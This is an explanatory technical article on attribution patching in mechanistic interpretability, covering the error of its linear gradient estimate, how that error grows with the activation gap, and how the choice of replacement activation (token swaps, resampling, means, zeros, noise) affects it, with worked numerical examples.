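# Attribution Patching Error: The Size of the Activation Gap and the Point Where the Gradient Is Taken

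## What attribution patching estimates

Attribution patching is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their answers. It estimates how much each internal part of a network contributes to a particular output. The method approximates a slower experiment, activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one internal value with another, runs the rest of the network, and records how much the output changes. Repeating that experiment for every part of a large model takes thousands to billions of runs, while attribution patching takes three passes through the model regardless of the number of parts. It does this by assuming that the output changes linearly with each replaced value, and it uses a gradient as the slope.

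Nanda describes the method in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of a project from February and March 2022 at the AI company Anthropic, and recommends it for exploration. A researcher first makes the estimates, which take little compute, then runs the exact experiment on the parts that scored highest. An overestimate does little harm because the exact experiment reveals it, but an underestimate is worse because the researcher never runs that experiment on a part that matters but scores near zero.

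### The model, the prompts and the metric

A language model takes a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a number called a logit for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a more probable token. Most current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how they turn text into logits. Each token first becomes a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research uses, the list has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an output from them and adds it back to the vector at each position in the text. The running sum at a position, made up of the token's embedding and everything the layers have added so far, is called the residual stream. Attention layers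 consist of several heads, which work in parallel and carry information from one position to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers consist of thousands of neurons each and work on one position at a time. A final step turns the residual stream into logits.

An activation is the vector or number that some part of the model outputs while processing a particular prompt. Activations vary from prompt to prompt, while the model's weights stay the same. A component is whichever part the researcher chooses to patch, from a single neuron to the residual stream at one position.

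One pair of prompts serves as the example throughout. The first is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the sensible next word is "Mary". The second prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the sensible next word. Researchers call this task indirect object identification. The model's pass over the first prompt is the clean run, and its pass over the second is the corrupted run.

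The experiment also needs a metric, a single number that measures the behaviour. Nanda uses the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and puts it at about 3 in GPT-2 Small, which makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John" (e³ ≈ 20). Part of any such score is unrelated to grammar. For example, GPT-2 Small has a fixed bias of about 1 towards "John", the more common word, which cancels when the researcher averages over the pair and the same pair with the names swapped.

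The two sentences are deliberately nearly identical. Both are in English and both call for a name, so the components that handle those facts behave much the same in both runs. Patching between the runs therefore picks out the components that deal with who gave the bag to whom, but not the ones that establish that a name should come next. Because a transformer of this kind processes text from left to right, every activation before the changed word is identical in the two runs, so patching there has no effect.

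### Noising and denoising

To patch a component exactly, the researcher saves its activation while running one prompt, then runs the other prompt and replaces the component's activation with the saved one. The model then recomputes everything after that component using the new value. The resulting change in the metric is the component's effect, including all indirect effects through later layers.

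This works in two directions, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the standard names. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and shows what breaks the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and shows what restores it. (The replacement need not come from another prompt at all: zero ablation and mean ablation use zeros or an average.)

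Nanda's own exact patches on the John and Mary pair are denoising patches, applied to the residual stream at each layer and position of GPT-2 Small. In the early layers, only patching the position of the changed name restored the answer "Mary". Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last word of the sentence and stayed there through the final layer. So the information about which name occurs twice moves from the changed name to the last word in those two layers, without passing through the words in between.

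Noising and denoising can give different results for the same component, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small logical example. Roughly, noising tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. To put the example into numbers, let components A and B each equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and let the metric be A × B, so that the behaviour needs both. Noising A takes the metric from 1 to 0, but denoising A leaves it at 0 because B is still 0. Now suppose instead that either component is enough to make the metric 1. Noising A leaves the metric at 1 because B is still 1, while denoising A takes it from 0 to 1. Noising therefore finds both components in the first case and neither in the second, and denoising does the reverse. Transformers contain both arrangements, since some heads depend on earlier heads and backup heads duplicate the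 work of others.

### The gap times the gradient

Write a for a component's activation in the run that receives the patch, and M(a) for the metric as a function of that activation, with everything upstream held fixed. The gap δ is the replacement activation minus a. Exact patching measures

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Attribution patching never evaluates M(a + δ). It uses the gradient of M at a, which is the list of slopes that give the change in the metric per unit change in each number of the activation. Training a network also relies on gradients, but those describe what happens when the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the activation moves. The estimate multiplies each slope by the matching entry of the gap and adds up the products:

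estimate = gradient · δ.

Suppose a head outputs two values, which are (2.0, 1.0) in the clean run and (1.5, 3.0) in the corrupted run, so for noising the gap is (−0.5, 2.0). Let the gradient in the clean run be (1.2, −0.4). The estimate is 1.2 × (−0.5) + (−0.4) × 2.0 = −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4. If the clean metric was 3.0, attribution patching predicts that noising this head would lower it to 1.6. An exact patch might lower it to 2.1, a change of −0.9. The error, which is the true change minus the estimate, would be +0.5. The estimate would have the right sign, but its magnitude would be more than 50% too large.

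The linearization point is the activation at which the researcher computes the gradient. The estimate is nearly exact when the activation gap is very small, because a smooth function is approximately linear over a short distance. But the two prompts determine the size of the gap, which can be large, and the gradient describes the network's behavior only near the linearization point.

Because the attribution patching estimate is a sum of products, the estimate for a whole attention layer equals the sum of the estimates for its heads, and a head's estimate over the whole prompt equals the sum of its estimates at each position. Exact patching lacks this property. Estimates add up this way only within a layer. A head in layer 7 feeds the heads in layer 8, so adding their scores would count some of the same effect twice.

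Attribution patching needs a metric whose gradient is not zero at the linearization point. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that a popular metric, the KL divergence from the clean output, has zero gradient at the clean run. This metric measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from those of the clean run. It is zero in the clean run and can never be negative, so the clean run is a minimum. The gradient therefore vanishes there, and every component gets an estimate of zero whatever its true effect. Using a difference of logits as the metric avoids the problem.

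### Three passes instead of one per component

The estimate needs three things for each component: its clean activation, its corrupted activation and a gradient. One forward pass over each prompt supplies all the activations, and one backward pass from the metric back towards the input supplies all the gradients. Syed and colleagues note that an ordinary backward pass already computes these gradients as intermediate terms, so the researcher only has to keep them. The remaining subtraction, multiplication and addition take very little compute. Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for each replacement, because each one changes the computation that follows it.

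Nanda calculates how much less compute attribution patching needs on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide. With the usual head size of 64, it has 1,600 × 48 / 64 = 1,200 heads. Patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, roughly 30,000 times fewer than patching each head separately.

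Nanda concedes that the comparison is a bit unfair, since nobody sensible would search that way. One could patch each head at all positions together, which takes 1,200 passes, and then test only the heads that matter at each position separately. Against that search, the advantage shrinks to a few hundred times. It grows again for finer components such as neurons. GPT-2 XL has about 307,000 neurons, or about 31 million neuron-and-position pairs on the 100-token prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion such pairs for Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

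Comparing the number of passes overstates the time saved, partly because a graphics processor can run many patched passes as one batch. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed both methods on Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer. Attribution patching took about 0.3 seconds per layer, while patching every neuron in a layer exactly took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task, or roughly 190 to 430 times as long. The estimates were good in this setting, where their errors, summed over all neurons, were 1.4% to 1.8% of the summed true effects.

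### Which run supplies the gradient

The name "attribution patching" is used for two different calculations. Nanda subtracts the corrupted activation from the clean one and multiplies the difference by the gradient from the corrupted run. This estimates the effect of denoising, though Nanda adds that the method works equally well for noising. Syed and colleagues estimate the effect of noising by subtracting the clean activation from the corrupted one and multiplying by the gradient from the clean run. They apply this to edges, the connections between pairs of components, but the formula is the same. Kramár and colleagues also estimate noising with a clean-run gradient. They were interested in automatic searches for circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behaviour. These searches start from the intact model and noise more and more of it. They treat denoising as a separate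 use.

Zhang and Wang (2026) use both conventions in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. The introduction describes patching clean values into a corrupted input, with the straight-line approximation taken "around a corrupted activation". The table of notation defines a as the clean activation and a + δ as the counterfactual one, which is noising. This inconsistency doesn't affect the algebra, because the formulas hold for either starting activation. The follow-up by Zhang and colleagues starts from the clean run.

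Readers comparing scores across these papers have to check whether each score comes from noising or denoising. A head that supports the answer "Mary" gets a negative score under noising and a positive one under denoising, but this matters less because Syed and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues rank by absolute value. The sizes of the estimates also differ if the network's output curves between the two activations, because the slopes at the two ends are then different. The two estimates can both be correct, since they measure the effects of different patches.

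From here on, unless stated otherwise, the patch is noising and the gradient comes from the clean run. This means that a is the clean activation, δ is the replacement minus a, and a component that supports the clean answer has a negative effect.

Both factors in the formula depend on a choice the researcher makes. The gap depends on the replacement activation, and the method doesn't limit how large the gap can be. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 Small, the estimates matched exact patching well for the outputs of single heads but badly for whole residual streams, where the gap is much larger. The researcher therefore needs to know how far the replacement can be from the original before the linear estimate becomes inaccurate. The gradient depends on the linearization point, so the researcher must also choose whether to compute it in the clean run, in the corrupted run, or at activations in between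 that neither prompt produces.

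## How the error grows with the gap

The error in the linear estimate comes entirely from changes in the metric's slope between the original activation and the replacement. Taylor's theorem gives a formula for how fast this error grows as the two activations move apart.

### The formula for the error

Let m(t) = M(a + tδ) be the metric along the straight line from the clean activation a, at t = 0, to the replacement a + δ, at t = 1. The slope of m at t = 0 is gradient · δ, which is the attribution patching estimate. The true change Δ equals the average slope over the line. So the error, Δ minus the estimate, is the average amount by which the slope differs from its starting value.

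The second derivative m″(t) is the rate at which the slope changes. A change in slope at point t affects only the remaining 1 − t of the line, so adding up all the changes gives

error = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) m″(t) dt.

An activation usually consists of many numbers, so the metric's second derivatives form a square table H, called the Hessian, with one row and one column per number. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the metric's slope for number i changes as number j increases. The expression δᵀHδ is the sum of all the entries of H, each multiplied by the i-th and j-th entries of the gap δ, where ᵀ marks the first δ as a row. When H is computed at the clean activation, this sum equals m″(0), the curvature along the gap at its start.

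If the curvature kept that value along the whole line, the error would be exactly ½δᵀHδ, since ∫₀¹ (1 − t) dt = ½. In general the curvature changes too, which leaves a remainder. To bound it, write ‖δ‖ for the length of the gap, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and let L be a limit on how much H changes per unit of distance along the line. (The size of a change in H is the largest factor by which that change can stretch a vector.) At point t the distance from the start is t‖δ‖, so the curvature along the gap differs from its starting value by at most Lt‖δ‖³. Weighting this by 1 − t and integrating gives a factor of 1/6. Altogether,

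error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder, where |remainder| ≤ L‖δ‖³/6.

Zhang and Wang derive the formula this way. The two-number attention head from earlier had a gap of (−0.5, 2.0) and an error of +0.5. Suppose H has 0.4 and 0.2 on its diagonal and −0.1 in both off-diagonal entries. Then δᵀHδ = 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 + 2 × (−0.1) × (−1) = 1.1. Half of that is 0.55, so the remainder is 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05. The gap has a length of about 2.06, so with L = 0.05 the bound would be about 0.07, which is large enough to cover the remainder.

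### Doubling the gap

If the gap doubles in length but keeps its direction, the estimate doubles, the quadratic term ½δᵀHδ quadruples, and, for fixed L, the bound on the remainder grows eightfold. As long as the quadratic term makes up most of the error, the absolute error grows roughly with the square of the gap, and the relative error (the error divided by the true change) grows roughly in proportion to the gap.

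In a simple example, a component's activation is a single number x, the metric is M(x) = x + 0.1x² + 0.01x³, and the clean activation is x = 0. The slope there is 1, so the estimate equals the gap. The second derivative there is 0.2, so the quadratic term is 0.1 times the square of the gap. The third derivative is 0.06 everywhere, so L = 0.06, and the remainder equals its upper bound for positive gaps.

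| Gap | True change | Estimate | Quadratic term | Remainder | Total error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.48 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 19% |
| 4 | 6.24 | 4 | 1.60 | 0.64 | 2.24 | 36% |
| −4 | −3.04 | −4 | 1.60 | −0.64 | 0.96 | 32% |

Doubling the gap from 1 to 2 multiplies the error by 4.4, and doubling it again to 4 multiplies the error by 4.7. Both factors are a little above 4 because the error has a cubic part as well as a quadratic one. The relative error slightly less than doubles each time, because its denominator, the true change, also grows faster than the gap. The quadratic and cubic parts are equal at a gap of 10. Beyond that, the absolute error grows more like the cube of the gap, and the relative error levels off towards 100%.

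The third and last rows have gaps of equal length, but the error in the last row is less than half as large. The quadratic term has the same sign whichever way the activation moves, but the remainder here changes sign, so the estimate is too small in one direction and too large in the other.

### Zhang and Wang's experiments

Zhang and Wang tested attribution patching on models from five families: GPT-2 Small, Pythia (mainly the 410M and 2.8B versions), Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2 (2B and 9B) and Llama-3.1-8B. These models all came out between 2019 and 2024 and are small by current standards.

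The three main tasks were indirect object identification, again with a name swap; Greater-Than, in which a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should be completed with a later year; and factual completion. In the last two, the corruption replaced the token at position 3 with a random vocabulary token, a harsher change than a name swap. The metric was the log-probability of the correct next token, and the main comparisons used between 35 and 280 prompts each. The components ranged from single neurons and attention heads to the whole residual stream, and exact patching gave the true effects.

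Zhang and Wang report two measures of error. The first is the median relative error over all pairs of component and prompt. The second, which they call top-5 relative error, is the mean absolute error for the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of the true effects.

A figure of one kind says very little about a figure of the other. For attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, the median relative error was 7.4%, while the top-five error on factual completion was 51.7%. The median describes a typical component, and most components have little to do with the task. The top-five error describes the few that a researcher is looking for, and these can carry most of the error. In a small example on GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total. (Their summed errors for Gemma-2-9B, given earlier, are a third measure and don't compare with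 either of these.)

### Checking the bound

To check the bound on the remainder, Zhang and Wang tested every attention head on 20 prompts, which gave 2,877 usable pairs of head and prompt in GPT-2 and 4,152 in Gemma-2-2B. For each pair, they subtracted the linear estimate and the quadratic term from the exact effect and compared the remainder with L‖δ‖³/6. Because L can't be read directly from a network, they estimated it by computing Hδ at the start, middle and end of the line and taking the fastest change between neighbouring points.

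The bound held for 82% of pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The theorem guarantees it for every pair when L is the true value, so the failures show that estimating L from three points and one direction sometimes gives too low a value. The bound was also fairly loose, with a median of 3.4 times the actual remainder in GPT-2 and 7.6 times in Gemma-2-2B.

The more surprising result is that the bound held more often in the model with the longer gaps. The median gap was 0.73 in GPT-2 and 4.81 in Gemma-2-2B, about 6.6 times as long. The median bound was about 37 times as large in Gemma. It would have been nearly 300 times as large if L were the same in both models, but the median L was about seven times smaller in Gemma. Raw lengths mean little across models, because they depend on how activations are scaled. Making an activation ten times larger and the weights applied to it ten times smaller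 leaves the network's output unchanged, but makes the gap ten times as long and L a thousand times smaller. Only combinations such as L‖δ‖³ stay the same.

L also varies within a model. In GPT-2 its median fell steadily from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, a factor of 650, and the bound failed mostly in the first layer. Zhang and Wang attribute this trend to late activations having less of the network ahead of them, and so less nonlinearity to bend their effect. That sounds right, but Gemma-2-2B shows no such trend. Its medians stayed between about 0.0001 and 0.0009, with isolated spikes in layers 3 and 7. Zhang and Wang suggest that Gemma's different attention and MLP design spreads the nonlinearity more evenly. Whatever the reason, a gap in a late layer is not necessarily safer than one of the same length in an early layer.

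### Where the square law stops

The square law applies when the gap is small enough for the quadratic term to dominate the error. Beyond that, if the metric saturates, the absolute error grows more slowly than the square of the gap. For example, let M(x) = 1 − e^(−x), again starting from x = 0, where the slope is 1. For a gap of 0.5, the true change is 0.39 and the error is −0.11, close to the quadratic term of −0.125. For a gap of 4, the true change is only 0.98 and the error is −3.02, while the quadratic term is −8. Doubling the gap to 8 makes the error −7.0, which is 2.3 times as large, not 4 times as it would be under the square law. The estimate is still useless at these larger gaps, because the relative error rises from 27% at a gap of 0.5 to about 300% at 4 and 700% at 8.

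Zhang and Wang found that adding the quadratic term raised the top-five error of the linear estimate from 22.3% to 47.5% in Pythia-410M on indirect object identification. They conclude that the name swap produced gaps too large for a second-order expansion. The problem is milder for one head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names. It ranked 7th by its true effect of 0.77, but 27th by its linear estimate of 0.17. The quadratic term supplies about 0.23 of the missing 0.59, so more than half of the error lies in the remainder. According to Zhang and Wang, attribution patching tends to underestimate heads like this one, whose large clean activations lead to large gaps when the names change.

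Whether an activation gap is too large depends partly on the size of the residual stream. Layer normalization rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it, so, as Nanda points out, what matters is the size of the change relative to the stream. For example, adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to the stream turns the stream's direction by about 3 degrees if the stream has length 100, but by about 27 degrees if it has length 10. Replacing one head's output usually changes a small part of the stream, whereas replacing the whole stream can change nearly all of it.

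Relative error also stops depending on the size of the gap when the estimate or the true change is close to zero. If M(x) = 0.1x², the slope at 0 is zero, so the relative error is 100% for every gap starting there. If M(x) = x − 0.25x², a gap of 4 from the same point produces no true change, but the estimate is 4. Nanda describes something similar in GPT-2 Small's backup heads, which take over when another head fails. Their nonlinear responses largely cancel over the full step from one run to the other, but not at the point where the researcher takes the gradient. The estimate therefore assigns a large effect to a head whose exact effect is small. Nanda is not very concerned about this error because it draws attention to a head worth studying.

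The formula assumes that second derivatives change gradually, which is not true of some networks. A ReLU, a function that outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, has a corner at zero. For example, suppose M(x) = ReLU(x − 1) and the clean activation is x = 0. The gradient and the second derivative are both zero there, so the linear estimate is exact up to a gap of 1. Beyond that, the error grows linearly with the gap, and no measurement at the clean activation can reveal it.

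Such corners are visible in trained networks. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) examines a small ReLU transformer trained on modular addition, using a coefficient that depends on the network's local derivative. For one of the frequencies the network uses, the median change in this coefficient between neighbouring points was 0.0000 when the same ReLUs were active at both points and 0.0558 when they were not. Zhang and Wang tested models that use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, and they calculate that the third derivative never exceeds about 0.78 for GeLU, which GPT-2 uses, or 0.31 for SiLU, which is part of Llama's MLP layers. A finite L therefore exists along any ordinary patch, though it may be large.

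Even in a smooth network, the output can change sharply over a short distance in activation space. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports an experiment that interpolates between residual stream activations from different prompts, just after the first layer. The output hardly changes within a stable region, then changes sharply at the region's boundary. A path between two prompts typically crosses one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of individual gates in the MLP layers switch sign along it. The boundaries become sharper with more training and in larger models. The gradient well inside a region is close to zero, so a linear estimate based on it would miss most of the change at the boundary.

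The gap also has a lower limit, below which shortening it no longer reduces the relative error. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026, *Chaos in reason*) added random vectors of various lengths to a token's embedding in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and followed the disturbance through the layers. In the middle layers, its size grew as the initial length to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, which is almost perfectly linear. But below a certain initial length, the disturbance stopped shrinking. The model computed with 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.0005 apart near 1, and rounding errors outweighed anything smaller. For gaps that small, an exact patch mostly measures rounding.

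### Why direction matters

The quadratic term depends on the gap's direction as well as its length. Suppose H has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A gap of (2, 0) gives a quadratic term of +2, and a gap of (0, 2) gives −2. A gap of (1.41, 1.41) is just as long and points halfway between them, but it gives zero because the two curvatures cancel.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how much the effect of changing an activation depends on the direction of the change, in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. They rotated residual stream activations in an early layer towards a chosen direction without changing their length, then recorded how much the later activations or the output changed. Sensitivity differed by a factor of up to about 70 between the least and most responsive directions when measured by KL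 divergence in the output. Small rotations had little effect in any direction, but the effect grew sharply as the rotations got larger.

Some of their directions came from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". These produced stronger responses than random directions. Unlike mixtures of random directions, an even mixture of two such directions needed extra rotation to produce the same response, after allowing for how sensitive the model was to each one separately.

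This matters for attribution patching because a token swap produces a gap like the one between "he" and "she", not a random one. Random noise of the same length is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error on a real prompt pair, and it will probably make the model look more linear than it is. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured responses, not the errors of linear estimates, and a strong response could in principle be linear. But a response that starts nearly flat and then climbs steeply is not linear, and a gradient taken on the flat part is too small.

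### Curvature in the rest of the network

H depends on everything between the patched activation and the metric, which can be dozens of layers. The component's own curvature is much easier to compute, but it leaves out those later layers. For an MLP neuron with input z and activation function f, this curvature is the second derivative f″(z).

The chain rule shows what this leaves out. Write D for the metric as a function of the neuron's output, so that M(z) = D(f(z)). Then

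M″ = D″ × (f′)² + D′ × f″.

The first term comes from the later network and doesn't involve f″. With f′ = 0.8, f″ = 0.1, D′ = 0.5 and D″ = 2, the first term is 1.28 and the second is 0.05. The total of 1.33 is about 13 times the neuron's own curvature. An attention head's output enters the residual stream through a linear map, so it has no local curvature and the whole error arises later in the network.

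Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the whole network with the neuron's own curvature, f″(z), for neurons in three model families. The network's curvature was between 2 and 66 times the neuron's own, and the correlation between them was 0.04. When they tried to correct the estimates using f″(z), the error rose above 750%. The ratio depends on the metric's units, since multiplying the metric by 10 makes the network's curvature ten times larger and leaves f″(z) unchanged. The correlation doesn't depend on units, so it is the stronger evidence that a neuron's own curvature is no guide to the error. A usable correction has to measure curvature through the whole network.

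If the curvature is strong enough, the estimate can have the wrong sign. For example, if the estimate is +1 and the curvature it leaves out contributes −1.5, the true effect is −0.5. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports such a reversal in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. For "directional" changes to the instructions, exact patching gave a negative effect, while attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change. Across all the effects compared in this model, the two methods showed no significant correlation (r = 0.089). For the other types of change, the estimates were reasonable in the early layers but fell increasingly short in the later ones. The decline of L in GPT-2 would suggest the opposite trend.

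## Choosing the replacement activations

A researcher can do little about how sharply a network's output curves, but can choose the replacement activation. It usually comes from a nearly identical prompt, an unrelated prompt, or a run with noise added to the embeddings, though averages and zeros are also common. These replacements lie at very different distances from the clean activation. The components that patching identifies also depend on the replacement, so the nearest one isn't always the best.

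### Expected distances

Suppose that a component's activation a varies over some collection of prompts and has mean μ. Its total variance V is the average squared distance between a and μ. For any fixed replacement c, the gap is

c − a = (c − μ) − (a − μ).

Suppose ablation replaces an activation a, whose mean is μ, with a constant c. The squared length of the gap c − a is ‖c − μ‖² + ‖a − μ‖², minus a cross term that averages to zero because a − μ does. The expected squared gap is therefore V + ‖c − μ‖², where V is the average of ‖a − μ‖². Zero ablation sets c = 0, which gives V + ‖μ‖². Mean ablation sets c = μ, which gives V, the smallest value possible for any constant.

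A replacement a′ from another prompt also varies. If it has the same mean μ and total variance V as a, the expected squared gap between them is 2V minus twice the average of (a′ − μ) · (a − μ). That average equals ρV, where ρ is the correlation between the two activations, so the expected squared gap is 2V(1 − ρ). For an unrelated prompt, ρ = 0 and the expected squared gap is 2V.

With V = 4, ‖μ‖² = 9 and, for the paired prompt, ρ = 0.9, the distances are:

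| Replacement | Expected squared gap | Value | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | V + ‖μ‖² | 13 | 3.6 |
| Unrelated prompt | 2V | 8 | 2.8 |
| Mean | V | 4 | 2.0 |
| Paired prompt | 2V(1 − ρ) | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If the curvature were the same in every direction, the quadratic part of the error would be about 16 times as large for zeros as for the paired prompt. The relative error would be roughly four times as large, because it grows with the length of the gap rather than its square.

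The order of the rows depends on μ, V and ρ. Zeros are closer than an unrelated prompt whenever ‖μ‖² is smaller than V, and a paired prompt is closer than the mean only if ρ exceeds 0.5. Both μ and V also depend on the collection of prompts. If the prompts are all sentences built like the John and Mary example, μ includes whatever a component outputs for all of them, and V measures only the variation due to the names. Over ordinary text, the same component may have a much larger V and a different μ.

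### Token swaps

A token swap takes the replacement activations from a prompt that differs in one or a few tokens, as in the John and Mary pair. The changed name in that pair is the 10th of 14 tokens, counting the comma, so the gap is exactly zero at the first nine. Using zeros, means or activations from unrelated prompts generally changes the activations at those nine tokens too.

Even when the prompts are similar, the gap can be large at some positions. At the changed name, the early residual stream contains little besides the name's embedding, so ρ may be far below 0.9. ρ should be closer to 1 at later words, where the activations differ only because of what attention heads copy from the changed name.

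The two prompts also need the same number of tokens, or the activations at a given position won't correspond. Even then, they may not correspond. Nanda discusses a pair about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, whose names each split into four tokens. Nanda suspects that GPT-2 recognises one landmark at the third token of its name and the other at the fourth, because that is where each name becomes nearly unambiguous. If so, a denoising patch at one position can raise the logit of "Paris" relative to "Rome" by adding information about the Eiffel Tower, while a patch at the other can do so merely by removing information about the Colosseum.

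### Resampling from an unrelated prompt

Here the replacement is the component's activation on a prompt unrelated to the clean one. The patch removes everything specific to the clean prompt, including that it is in English and that a name comes next, so it reveals components that supply this context as well as those that handle the names. The expected squared gap is 2V, ten times that of the paired prompt in the example.

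The term "resample ablation" doesn't always mean this. Heimersheim and Nanda use it for noising in general, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for replacing an activation with its value on the input's own paired prompt. Results reported as resample ablation can therefore come from very small or very large activation gaps.

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on one pair of unrelated prompts, both text fragments from the Pile, a large public training dataset. One fragment is about a festival and the other about rules and regulations, and Pythia-410M predicts both well. For Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, they measured how many forward passes it takes to find the components with the largest true effects if the researcher checks components in order of their estimated effects. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on this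 pair than on closely matched pairs. Kramár and colleagues call this tentative evidence that the method doesn't depend on a precise control prompt.

This is encouraging for anyone who uses the estimates to decide which components to check first. It is weaker evidence about the size of the errors, because Kramár and colleagues measured how well the estimates rank the components, not how close they are to the true effects. If a larger gap inflated every estimate by half, the ranking would stay the same. The evidence is also limited because it comes from only one pair of fragments.

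Their formal definition of an effect excludes zero and mean ablation, because it requires an activation that the model produces on some prompt. But they speculate, without testing it, that their results would also hold for both, because the method worked on the random pair.

### Means and zeros

Mean ablation needs only a reference set of prompts to average over, and zero ablation needs no other prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its mean μ and its deviation from that mean. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, which is the part specific to the prompt. Zero ablation also removes the mean, which adds ‖μ‖² to the expected squared gap.

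For zero ablation the gap is −a, so the attribution patching estimate becomes

estimate = −gradient · a.

This takes one forward and one backward pass, with no corrupted run. Kramár and colleagues note that earlier researchers used similar scores to prune networks by deleting the parts that matter least. Nanda applies the same idea to attention weights, which set how much a head reads from each earlier position. Multiplying each weight by its gradient approximates the effect of setting it to zero, apart from the sign. This works on any text. Nanda finds the results insightful but warns that they no longer control for context. On the John and Mary sentence, the scores may pick up heads that only help predict that a name comes next.

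Much of a zero-ablation estimate can come from the head's mean activation. The two-number head from earlier has a clean activation of (2.0, 1.0) and a gradient of (1.2, −0.4), so the estimate for zero ablation is −(2.4 − 0.4) = −2.0. If the head's mean activation is (1.5, 1.5), the gap for mean ablation is (−0.5, 0.5) and the estimate is −0.6 − 0.2 = −0.8. The other −1.2, or 60% of the zero-ablation estimate, comes from the mean activation, which is the same for every prompt.

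Whether to count that part depends on the purpose. Later layers may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset, so zeroing the head can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* calls zero an arbitrary value because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component. It also describes optimal ablation, which uses the constant that minimises the model's loss. By the formula above, this constant can't be closer to the original activations on average than the mean is, although it raises the loss less.

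Setting units to zero and setting them to their mean should have similar effects in models whose mean activations are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) supports this. The study located the 1% of units most responsive to each of many grammatical phenomena, set them either to zero or to their mean, and compared the drops in accuracy on held-out sentences. In models from the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral families, whose means are close to zero, the correlation between the two sets of drops was 0.988 to 0.999. It was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero. GPT-2, where the choice between zeros and means matters most, is also the model on which researchers have tested attribution patching most often.

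*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that replacing activations with zeros or means had similar effects in Llama-3.1-8B. Setting the five heads that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to zero lowered performance by 40.6%, and setting them to their means lowered it by 36.3%. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure.

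Larger differences appear when researchers ablate most of a network at once to test whether a circuit works on its own. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) did this with circuits found on different bands of inputs. When it ablated individual edges in models with at least 410 million parameters, accuracy was at most 0.5% under zero ablation. Under mean ablation, accuracy was 14% to 68% across the models tested. The choice of replacement also affected whether circuits appeared to be specialised for their own band. Under resampling, circuits did slightly better on the band they were found on, and this advantage was statistically significant in every model. It was significant in none under mean ablation and vanished under zero ablation. The paper concludes that the advantage depended on the resampled activations and didn't reflect genuine specialisation.

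*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that zero ablation was harsher than mean ablation and gave more variable results. In one Llama model with about 3 billion parameters, keeping only a comparison group labelled "near-zero" scored higher on faithfulness to the full model (69.9) than keeping only the supposed circuit (64.0). Yet removing that group did much less damage (5.6) than removing the circuit (16.0). The paper suggests that zeroing everything else may also remove heads that interfere with the task.

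There is still a case for zeros, which *Thinking Sparks!* uses because the versions of mean ablation it tried often failed to distinguish between groups of heads. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the head is needed, in the sense that removing it completely harms the model, which seems fair. All of these comparisons used exact ablation, so they show how the replacement changes the model's behaviour but not how well a gradient predicts the change.

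### Gaussian noise

Another way to avoid writing a second prompt is to add random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens. Running the model on these noisy embeddings produces the replacement activations for later components. In the usual version, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, the noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. If the embeddings have total variance V, the expected squared gap at the embedding is about 9V. Swapping in an unrelated token would give 2V, so the noise moves the embedding about twice as far. Deeper in the network, the gap depends on how the layers in between transform the noise.

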